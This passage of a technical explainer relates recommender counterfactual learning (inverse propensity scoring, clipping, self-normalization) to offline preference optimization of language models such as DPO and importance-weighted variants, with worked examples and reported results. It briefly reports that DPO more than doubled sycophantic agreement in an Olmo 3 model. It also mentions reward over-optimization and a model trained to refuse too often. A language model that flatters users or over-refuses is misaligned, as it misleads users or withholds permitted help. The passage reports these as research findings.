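# Counterfactual learning in recommenders and offline preference optimization of language models: shared methods and shared failures

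## Learning from logged data in recommenders and language models

A recommender system picks what to show a person, such as a film, a news story or an advertisement. Counterfactual learning is the branch of machine learning that improves such a system using records of what it showed people and how they reacted, without running new experiments. Offline preference optimization similarly improves language models, the programs behind chatbots, using a fixed collection of judgments. Each judgment consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response somebody preferred.

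Both families of methods train a new system to produce different outputs from an earlier one, but they have feedback only on the earlier system's outputs. For example, the data doesn't show how the reader of one article would have responded to the next article in the queue, or how a grader would have judged a response that a model might have written but didn't.

The same terms apply to recommenders and language models. The context x is the system's input, which is a user's visit for a recommender and a prompt for a language model. The action a is the system's output, either an item or a whole response. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each context. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The logging policy μ is the policy that produced the actions in the training data.

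### The recommender log

*Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gives the standard description of the recommender's problem. "Bandit" refers to a slot machine, where a player sees the payout only for the lever they pulled. Each record in such a log holds the context x, the action a that the system took, the reward r that followed (a click, a purchase, minutes of reading), and the propensity p, the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. The paper uses a loss, which is low when the user is satisfied, instead of a reward, but flipping its sign turns it into one.

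In ordinary supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer, so anyone can score any prediction against it. Logged data doesn't allow this. Swaminathan and Joachims call its feedback "biased" because actions the old system chose often are over-represented, and "incomplete" because actions it didn't take on a given visit have no feedback. Companies therefore compare candidate systems with A/B tests, in which each candidate serves real users and collects its own data. These tests work, but each new candidate requires a new test.

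For example, suppose a site has one kind of visitor and three items, A, B and C. The logging policy shows A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.05. Their true rewards, which can be read as click rates, are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The logging policy's average reward is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.545 per visit, while showing C to everyone would yield 0.9. But whoever trains the new policy doesn't know the true rewards, and in a log of 1,000 visits only about 50 involve C.

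Suppose someone wants to know what a new policy would earn if it showed the three items equally often. The plain average of the logged rewards is no use, because it comes out near 0.545 whatever the new policy is. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) fixes this by reweighting. The value of the new policy in context x is an average over its own actions, and multiplying and dividing by μ turns that into an average over the logging policy's actions:

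V(π) = Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x,a) = Σ_a μ(a|x) · (π(a|x) / μ(a|x)) · r(x,a)

The log is a sample of exactly those actions, so the estimate from n records is

V_IPS(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i r_i · π(a_i|x_i) / p_i

The ratio in this formula is the importance weight w, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by that action's propensity. For the equal-shares policy, the weights are about 0.48 for A, 1.33 for B and 6.67 for C. The estimate averages 0.667 over many logs, the correct value.

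IPS uses the visitors who saw C to estimate how the others would have responded to it on average, which works because the logging policy chose among the items at random. It cannot show what a particular visitor who saw A would have done with C. If the logging policy never shows an item that the new policy would show, no weight can make up for the missing records. Even when every item is present, an estimate from a single log can be misleading because rare actions carry large weights. Here, the C visits are 5% of the log but supply 45% of the estimate.

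### The preference set

Language model developers usually start from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of responses that people wrote or selected as good examples. In the procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this SFT model produces two responses to each prompt, and human labelers choose between them. Each record contains the prompt x, the preferred response a_w and the rejected response a_l (w and l for winner and loser), but no reward or propensity.

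In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole response is a single action, and both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same policy. They use this model to explain over-optimization, in which a model's true quality falls while its estimated reward keeps rising. They consider this "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon", distinct from ordinary overfitting, because the labeled data don't cover all the alternatives, so the policy can't directly evaluate its own actions.

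A preference pair compares two actions in the same context, which a log of single recommendations never does, but this advantage is limited. Suppose the three-item policy above were a language model with only three possible responses. Of 1,000 pairs, about 350 would compare A with B, 70 would compare A with C and 25 would compare B with C. The remaining 555 would pair a response with itself and provide no information. The best response, C, would appear in only 95 informative pairs. A real model has far more than three possible responses, and nearly all of them appear in no pair.

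### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring a over b depends on the difference:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / (exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. With the rewards of the running example, labelers would prefer C to A with probability σ(0.4) (about 60%) and B to A with probability σ(0.1) (about 52.5%). So the labels are noisy even when the model is exactly right, and it takes many comparisons to learn that B has a higher reward than A.

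The model is a convenient simplification, and human preferences violate it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two violations: preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different labelers want different things, which no single reward function can represent.

Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

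### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. It then trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the SFT model. For one prompt the objective is

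J(π) = Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x,a) − β · Σ_a π(a|x) · log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the log probability ratio between the two policies, averaged over the new policy's responses. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the data it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

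This objective has an exact solution. Writing r as β · log(exp(r/β)) lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_a π(a|x) · log( π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β)) )

The inner denominator is almost a policy. It is never negative, but its values don't sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β), gives a proper policy:

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

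With this substitution the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π = π_r maximizes the objective. This best policy, π_r, is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

In the running example, suppose the logging policy is the reference and β = 0.1. The factor exp(r/β) is about 55 times larger for C than for A, which outweighs C's low starting probability. The solution gives A a probability of 0.17, B 0.17 and C 0.66, and raises the expected reward from 0.545 to about 0.78. This calculation uses the true rewards, which are unknown in practice.

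### The DPO loss, step by step

With only three possible responses, the solution can be computed directly, without reinforcement learning. For a language model, this is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give. RLHF avoids computing Z(x) by sampling responses from the model during training and adjusting the model by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which eliminates Z(x) algebraically.

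Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β · log(π_r(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β · log Z(x)

So a reward function can be read off from its own optimal policy, apart from the unknown β · log Z(x). That unknown is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

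r(x,a_w) − r(x,a_l) = β · log(π_r(a_w|x) / π_ref(a_w|x)) − β · log(π_r(a_l|x) / π_ref(a_l|x))

What remains is to replace the unknown optimal policy π_r with the model in training, π_θ, and to choose the parameters θ that make the observed preferences most probable. This is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the data set:

L_DPO(θ) = −average of log σ( β · log(π_θ(a_w|x) / π_ref(a_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(a_l|x) / π_ref(a_l|x)) )

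It is an ordinary classification loss that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity β · log(π_θ(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) is the implicit reward. In the example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are −0.14 for A, −0.04 for B and 0.26 for C. Each is below the true reward by β · log Z(x), which is 0.64 here, so the differences between the implicit rewards equal the differences between the true rewards.

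The unknown term cancels because labelers compared two responses to the same prompt. If they had scored each response out of ten instead, which is closer to what a recommender logs, the term would have remained and this derivation could not have been completed.

The DPO gradient gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues call this weighting factor an importance weight, but it is unrelated to propensities. The recommender's importance weight, w, corresponds to the ratio inside the logarithm of the implicit reward. If the reference policy is also the logging policy, π_θ/π_ref equals w, and the implicit reward is β · log w.

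Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the summarization test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time over those of a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The derivation shows only that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy is flexible enough to represent that optimum. The loss, however, evaluates the model only on responses in the data. Rafailov and colleagues raised but did not answer the question of how over-optimization would show up in DPO.

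### Where the two settings match and differ

| | Recommender log | Preference set |
|---|---|---|
| Context (x) | A user visit | A prompt |
| Action (a) | An item | A whole response |
| Logging policy (μ) | The recommender in service at the time | Often the SFT model, sometimes a mixture of other models |
| One record | Context, action, propensity, reward | Prompt, preferred response, rejected response |
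| Feedback | A number for one action | A choice between two actions |
| Ratio to the old policy | π/μ, multiplying the reward in IPS | π/π_ref, inside a logarithm in DPO |
| Missing feedback | Rewards of the items not shown | Judgments on every response outside the pair |

The most obvious difference is the size of an action. A recommendation may be one item from a catalogue, whereas a response can run to hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes to each token's probability compound. If a new policy makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely, the importance weight of the whole response is about 145. Earlier work on counterfactual learning also dealt with huge action spaces. Swaminathan and Joachims designed their method for outputs made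 of many labels at once, where the number of possible outputs doubles with every label. But long chains of dependent choices are much more typical of language models.

The kind of feedback differs too. A recommender's log records numerical rewards, which can show that all the options are poor. Preference data records only which option was preferred, so the labels would be the same even if A, B and C had rewards of −9.5, −9.4 and −9.1. IPS can estimate a new policy's expected reward directly from a recommender's log, but estimating it from preference data requires an assumption, such as Bradley-Terry, about how preferences relate to rewards.

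A recommender can log the probability, or propensity, of each choice as it makes it. Preference datasets generally lack propensities, and often the logging policy isn't a single model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), nearly half of the preference data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models, consists of pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers among the outputs of 23 models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs that set a response from a 32-billion-parameter model against one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, and neither is the model being trained. In such cases π_ref is not μ, and the identity between the implicit reward and β · log w no longer holds.

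### Offline preference training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the post-training of language models, which follows the initial training on bulk text, has moved to online reinforcement learning. The model keeps producing new responses and a program or a reward model scores them, so the feedback tracks the policy as it changes. Some recipes rely heavily on this method. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning phase that begins with tasks whose answers a program can check, moves on to software engineering and finishes with RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) merges the checkable tasks and RLHF into one stage.

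Offline training on fixed pairs is still used, mostly as an earlier stage that takes less compute than the reinforcement learning after it. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 after SFT to 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning, and a much longer reinforcement learning run later raised it to 78.1. DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6, before reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning gained more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. *Thomson* (2026) likewise uses two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, as a warm start that takes substantially less compute. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026)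 begins its five-stage sequence with an offline stage that combines DPO with a second loss on individual good and bad responses.

Fixed pairs are also still used where no program can check the answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The model's developers first used refusals written by humans, to which the SFT model gave low probability. They found that training on these made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, so they switched to refusals generated by the model itself.

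Other developers have used the DPO loss without fixed data. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's team sampled two responses from the current model for each prompt and had a reward model rank them. They report significantly better agreement with human preferences than with either SFT or offline DPO. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) explains a similar choice on the grounds that training on the model's own current responses avoids the mismatch that a fixed data set can create. This approach is comparable to running a new A/B test after every update to a recommender, and it relies on a reward model good enough to replace human judges.

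Problems introduced by offline training can persist through a later online stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user claims) at each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

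## Importance weights and their variance

The IPS estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over possible logs equals the new policy's true value, because the propensity in each weight cancels the probability with which the logging policy picked the action. Unbiasedness requires correct propensities and a logging policy that can pick every action the new policy can pick. It does not require a model of how users behave.

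In the variance, the propensity doesn't cancel. For a single context and n records,

Var(V_IPS) = (1/n) · ( Σ_a (π(a|x)² / μ(a|x)) · E[r² | x,a] − V(π)² )

where E[r² | x,a] is the average squared reward of action a. The propensity sits in the denominator, so halving it doubles that action's term in the sum.

### A policy that always picks C

In the three-item example, the logging policy showed C with probability 0.05. A new policy that always shows C gives each logged C a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and every other record a weight of zero. The expected estimate is 0.05 × 20 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is the new policy's true value.

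But about 950 of the 1,000 logged visits now contribute nothing to the estimate. If the reward is a click, each click on C adds 0.02, and chance variation in the number of clicks gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.13. If C happened to appear 60 times instead of 50, and 54 of those visitors clicked, the estimate would be 1.08, which is impossible for a click rate. An A/B test that showed C to 1,000 visitors would have a standard error below 0.01, and the log would need about 190 times as many visits to match that precision.

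The average squared weight in the log, called the coverage coefficient, is a convenient measure of this problem. It equals the average weight over the new policy's actions, because Σ_a μ · w² = Σ_a π · w. It is 1 for the logging policy, 2.8 for the equal-shares policy and 20 for the policy that always picks C.

*Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) gives a smaller example of the same problem. An action with a 1% propensity has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 records. If it does, and the new policy favors it, that one record can weigh as much as 100 ordinary ones, or about half of the total weight. In a real log of 21 million examples from Criteo, an online advertising company, Ma and colleagues found a largest weight of 49,000. Weights average 1 when the propensities are right, so this one record counts as much as 49,000 average records.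 They describe the variance of these weights as unbounded, in which case collecting more data doesn't shrink the error at the usual rate.

### Capping the weight and flooring the propensity

Clipping trades some of this variance for bias. One version caps the weight, replacing w with min(w, M) for some limit M. The other puts a floor under the propensity, replacing p with max(p, τ) before computing the weight. With rewards of zero or more, both can only lower the expected estimate, by these amounts:

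Cap: Σ_a max(0, π(a|x) − M · μ(a|x)) · r(x,a)

Floor: Σ_a π(a|x) · max(0, 1 − μ(a|x)/τ) · r(x,a)

A cap of 10 and a floor of 0.1 both reduce the weight of 20 to 10, but they treat other policies differently.

| Policy | True value | Standard error of IPS, 1,000 visits | Expected estimate, cap 10 | Expected estimate, floor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.545 | 0.523 |
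| Equal shares | 0.667 | 0.044 | 0.667 | 0.517 |
| Always C | 0.900 | 0.13 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The cap affects only policies that differ greatly from the logging policy, while the floor reduces the weight of rare actions under every policy, including the logging policy itself. In this example, the best policy ranks last under both kinds of clipping.

The two forms of clipping also lead to different policies when used in training. With unlimited data, capping the weight at 10 means that showing C more than half the time adds nothing to C's estimated value, so the best policy by that estimate splits its choices evenly between C and B and earns 0.75. Flooring the propensity at 0.1 makes C appear to be worth 0.45 at any probability, so the best policy by that estimate always shows B and earns 0.6.

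Ma and colleagues show how to bound the cap's bias using only the log. Without the cap, the weights average 1, so the expected bias is at most the amount by which the capped weights' average falls below 1, times the largest possible reward. For the policy that always picks C, the capped weights average 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual bias is 0.45.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the rewards. If the site recorded the rewards as −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the cap would raise the estimate for always showing C from −0.1 to −0.05, and poorly covered actions would look better than they are. Swaminathan and Joachims scale their losses to lie between −1 and 0, which corresponds to rewards between 0 and 1. Other ways to reduce the noise include dividing by the sum of the weights, adding a model of the reward, and penalizing policies whose estimates vary a lot.

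Variance increases when the weight covers several choices in a row. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from whole sessions, with a weight that multiplies the ratios of several steps. A weight with only one factor was not enough. Training with no weights gave worse off-policy estimates of the policy's value, although the model reproduced the log's high-reward actions more faithfully. The best cap was surprisingly low, at 0.5. Even an action whose probability hasn't changed has a weight of 1, which this cap halves. With that cap, the weights can no longer be used to estimate the policy's value, and mostly reduce the influence of actions that the new policy has made less likely.

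### Weights on whole responses

For a language model, the importance weight of a response is a product with one factor per token:

w(a|x) = Π_t π(a_t | x, a_<t) / μ(a_t | x, a_<t)

Here a_t is the t-th token and a_<t is the tokens before it. If a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.02 at every token, its weight is about 52. If the ratio is 0.98 at every token, the weight is about 0.018. A 2% shift per token, up in one response and down in the other, therefore makes the first count about 3,000 times as much as the second.

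Real ratios vary from token to token. Suppose their logarithms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the weights must average 1, the median weight for a 200-token response is 0.37, and the average squared weight is 7.4. For 1,000 tokens, the median is 0.007 and the average square is about 22,000. Most responses then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on whether the data include one of the few responses with enormous weights.

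The available remedies give up exactness in different ways, and they don't all estimate the same thing.

*Token-level ratios* weight each token's gradient by that token's own ratio and leave out the ratios of the other 199 tokens. This estimates the effect of changing the choice of one token while the old policy writes everything before and after it. The sum of these effects is the correct gradient when the two policies are identical and a good approximation while they are close. As the policies diverge, the new policy writes different text before each token, and token-level ratios don't account for that difference.

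*Length-normalized sequence ratios* take the T-th root of the weight of a T-token response, which gives the geometric mean of its token ratios. The weights of 52 and 0.018 become 1.02 and 0.98. The normalized weights vary much less, but multiplying rewards by them doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value. They measure average drift per token. If every token ratio is 1.02, a 20-token response and a 200-token response get the same normalized weight, though their true weights are 1.5 and 52.

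*Truncation* keeps the full product but caps its value. As in the three-item example, the estimate is correct for responses below the cap and too small for those above it. Because a few responses can account for most of the total weight, a cap low enough to control the variance can remove most of the value we want to estimate.

*PPO's clipping* applies to token-level ratios. Write ρ for a token's ratio and Â for its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO maximizes the average of

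min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For a good token (Â > 0), this is exactly a capped importance weight, min(ρ, 1 + ε) · Â. For a bad token (Â < 0), it is max(ρ, 1 − ε) · Â, so the weight has a lower limit and no upper one. In both cases the result is a lower bound on the unclipped token-level estimate.

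Clipping has a different purpose in PPO than in a recommender. It removes the incentive to move the policy any further on the current batch of responses. Here μ is the policy that produced that batch, at most a few updates ago, so ρ starts at 1 and the initial variance is small. Once a good token's ratio passes 1.2, or a bad token's ratio drops below 0.8, the gradient from that token is zero. This clipping can't correct for data collected long ago by a very different model.

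### Why DPO's log ratios are not weights

The DPO loss contains the ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy for each response, but its gradient shows that these ratios do not correct for the difference between the data and the current model.

Write r̂(a) = β · log(π_θ(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) for the implicit reward. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(r̂(a_w) − r̂(a_l)). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and π_ref doesn't depend on the parameters θ, so its gradient is zero. This leaves

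∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(a_l) − r̂(a_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(a_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(a_l|x) )

The gradient of the IPS estimate is the average of r_i · w_i · ∇log π(a_i|x_i), so each record is multiplied by its importance weight w_i. The DPO gradient has no importance weight. Besides β, its only multiplier is σ(r̂(a_l) − r̂(a_w)), which lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for wrongly ranked pairs. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

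When the reference policy is the logging policy, the multiplier equals w_l^β / (w_w^β + w_l^β), where w_w and w_l are the importance weights of the preferred and rejected responses. Only the ratio of the two weights matters. The multiplier is 0.5 whether both responses have weights of 52 or both have weights of 0.018. Under importance weighting, the first pair would count about 2,750 times as much as an average pair, and the second 0.0003 times as much. So DPO does not down-weight a pair of responses that the current model would almost never write.

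Other reweightings of DPO can cause the same confusion. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the response probabilities and find that the less probable response of a pair gets the larger gradient. They propose rebalancing the two gradients. The factor 1/π_θ behind this imbalance resembles an inverse propensity, but it comes from differentiating a logarithm and does not depend on the policy that produced the data.

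### What weighting a preference loss corrects

DPO may not need importance weights. IPS weights rewards because a policy's average reward depends on how often it takes each action. But in the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler's choice depends only on the two responses, not on how often they appear in the data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood therefore finds the right reward differences from any mix of pairs that covers the responses.

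The mix of pairs matters when the model can't fit all the preferences, because it then makes its errors where pairs are scarce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes over-optimization in RLHF this way. The best reward model for the SFT model's responses is generally not the best one for the responses of the policy in training, and more data from the SFT model can't close the gap.

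Suppose a crude reward model can only give A, B and C equally spaced rewards, while the true reward rises by 0.1 from A to B and by 0.3 from B to C. Most pairs from the logging policy compare A with B, so the fitted step is about 0.15. If the pairs are reweighted to match the policy from the previous section that chooses C 66% of the time, the fitted step rises to about 0.21. Both steps are too small for the gap between B and C, but the reweighted model makes a smaller error on C, which this policy mostly chooses. The weights change how much each pair counts, but they add no information about responses outside the data and don't change which response in a pair should win.

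In *WPO* (2024), Zhou and colleagues proposed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), an early method of this kind. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that grows with the current model's length-adjusted probability of the two responses, so pairs that the model could plausibly have written count more. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which covers WPO among several preference methods for synthetic speech, explains that training treats the weights as constants. Otherwise, the model could reduce its loss by shrinking the weights instead of learning the preferences.

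WPO weights by the new policy's probability alone, without dividing by the logging policy's probability. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, this adjustment is correct only if the logging policy was uniform. In the three-item example, A makes up 70% of the logged actions. Weighting each action by the new policy's probability (0.17 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.66 for C) still leaves A with about 62% of the total weight. Dividing by the propensities as well would reduce A's share to the intended 17%.

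### Importance-Sampling DAAs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the full ratio. Direct alignment algorithms (DAAs) are DPO and its relatives, such as IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The starting point is an approximation of the DPO loss. Let Δ be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. When training begins, Δ = 0, and near that point the loss is approximately

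log 2 − (β/2) · average of Δ + (β²/8) · average of Δ²

The middle term pushes the model to prefer the winners. The last term penalizes the model for leaving the reference policy. If the pairs come from the current policy, the last term's gradient is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the penalty has the effect intended in the RLHF objective. With fixed pairs from the reference policy, the two gradients match only near the start of training. Nguyen and colleagues argue that as the model moves away from the reference policy, the offline penalty starts to push probability toward responses outside the data, which have no labels.

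Their remedy, which they call IS-DPO when they apply it to DPO, has four steps for each pair:

1. Compute the log probability of both responses under the current model and the reference model, as DPO already does.
2. Multiply the two sequence ratios to get the pair's weight, w = (π_θ(a_w|x)/π_ref(a_w|x)) · (π_θ(a_l|x)/π_ref(a_l|x)).
3. Cap the weight at a limit.
4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by the capped weight and update the model.

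If the cap is removed and the two policies can produce the same responses, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on fresh pairs from the current model. The weighted penalty then has the same gradient as the KL divergence. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested the penalty in a toy problem with four actions. At low β, the gradient of the ordinary DPO penalty soon pointed away from the KL gradient, sometimes in the opposite direction, while the gradient of the weighted penalty stayed close to the KL gradient.

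Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. For summarizing Reddit posts, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labeled the training pairs and scored the results. They trained for two passes over the data with β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its regularized variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO and the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues didn't show this decline.

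The best cap on the pair's weight was e, or about 2.7, with a win rate of about 92% over the preferred summaries in the data. This cap is very tight, since two 200-token responses with a ratio of 1.02 at every token would have a weight of about 2,750 without it. Pairs can therefore lose nearly all their influence but can hardly gain any. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average ratio fell during training, which made the updates smaller. They compare the effect to early stopping, which ends training before the model gets worse. This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs and how much from smaller updates. A comparison with DPO whose updates shrink on the same schedule would help to separate the two.

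The experiments on dialogue and instruction following used one pass of training with β = 0.05 on two other preference sets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) and UltraFeedback. The baselines included RPO, which adds an SFT loss, and a version of DPO that penalizes length.

| Method | HH, reward model win rate (%) | HH, GPT-4 win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
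| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared method | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO does slightly better than plain DPO on every measure. The GPT-4 comparison on HH used 256 prompts (with GPT-4o mini as the judge, according to the appendix), so chance alone could move a single run's win rate by two or three points. The summarization results are stronger evidence because they cover the whole course of training, but they come from one small model and a simulated judge. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute to test larger models.

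### Weighting the reward model instead

Ackermann and colleagues weight the loss of a separate reward model by the same product of two sequence ratios. They train a policy with PPO, refit the reward model on the original pairs with weights for the new policy, and then continue PPO. This needs no new labels. The variance problem recurs in their bound on the reward model's error, which grows in proportion to the largest weight.

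Their experiments also provide an independent test of WPO, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The figures are percentage win rates against reference responses, and the last column shows the result after three rounds of PPO.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | PPO with reweighted reward model (GRPO for 6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
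| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

GRPO is a variant of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. WPO did better than DPO in three of the four summarization tests and worse in both chat tests. Only the first row is an average over several training runs, so most of these differences could be noise.

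The reweighted reward model did better than everything else in all six rows, but the importance weights may not account for most of the improvement. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 52 into 1.004. They also changed the KL penalty, measuring it from the previous round's policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate single-run comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no consistent trend. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where they could use the weights without shrinking them, the method came close to the best policy while ordinary PPO stalled.

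## Propensity overfitting and falling response probabilities

Importance weights average 1 over many possible logs if the new policy does not depend on the log. Training breaks this condition because it searches for the policy with the best estimate on one log, and it can raise that estimate by giving the logged actions unusually large weights.

Suppose a recommender serves four users once each and picks uniformly among ten items, so every propensity is 0.1. Every item would satisfy every user equally well, with a reward of 1, so the true value of any policy is 1. Now take the policy that always gives each user the item in the log. Each weight is 1/0.1 = 10, and

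V_IPS = (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 10

The copying policy's score of 10 is ten times what any policy can earn. If the site subtracts 2 from every reward, making each −1, users' tastes don't change, but the copying policy now scores −10. The best-scoring policies then never pick a logged item, and they score 0 although their true value is −1. An arbitrary constant therefore determines whether training copies the log or avoids it.

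In a second 2015 paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims named this fault propensity overfitting. Ordinary overfitting fits chance patterns in the rewards, but the rewards in the example above have none. In their own example, one action in each context is better than the rest. Suppose there are ten actions, and the best one earns 2 while the others earn 1. If no context repeats, the copying policy gets an estimate of at least 10, while the best policy's estimate stays near 2. The copied actions are random, so the copying policy actually earns about 1.1 on those contexts.

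The error would shrink if contexts repeated. If each of the four users came back 1,000 times, the most frequent item for each would appear about 115 times instead of the expected 100, and always choosing it would give an estimate of about 1.15. But contexts in real logs rarely repeat exactly, and preference sets often have only one pair per prompt. The error then depends largely on whether the model is flexible enough to treat every context separately, as large neural networks usually are. Clipping makes the false estimate smaller (a cap of 5 on the weights gives 5) but doesn't remove the incentive to overfit.

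### Dividing by the average weight

The average weight in the log reveals the problem. It should be close to 1, but it is 10 for the copying policy and 0 for the avoiding ones. Self-normalized IPS divides by it:

V_SN(π) = Σ_i w_i · r_i / Σ_i w_i

The estimate for the copying policy is now 40/40 = 1 with the original rewards and −40/40 = −1 with the shifted ones, both correct. The estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always falls within their range, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. It has some bias in small samples, which disappears as the log grows.

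Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, write the gradient in a form that shows why constants drop out:

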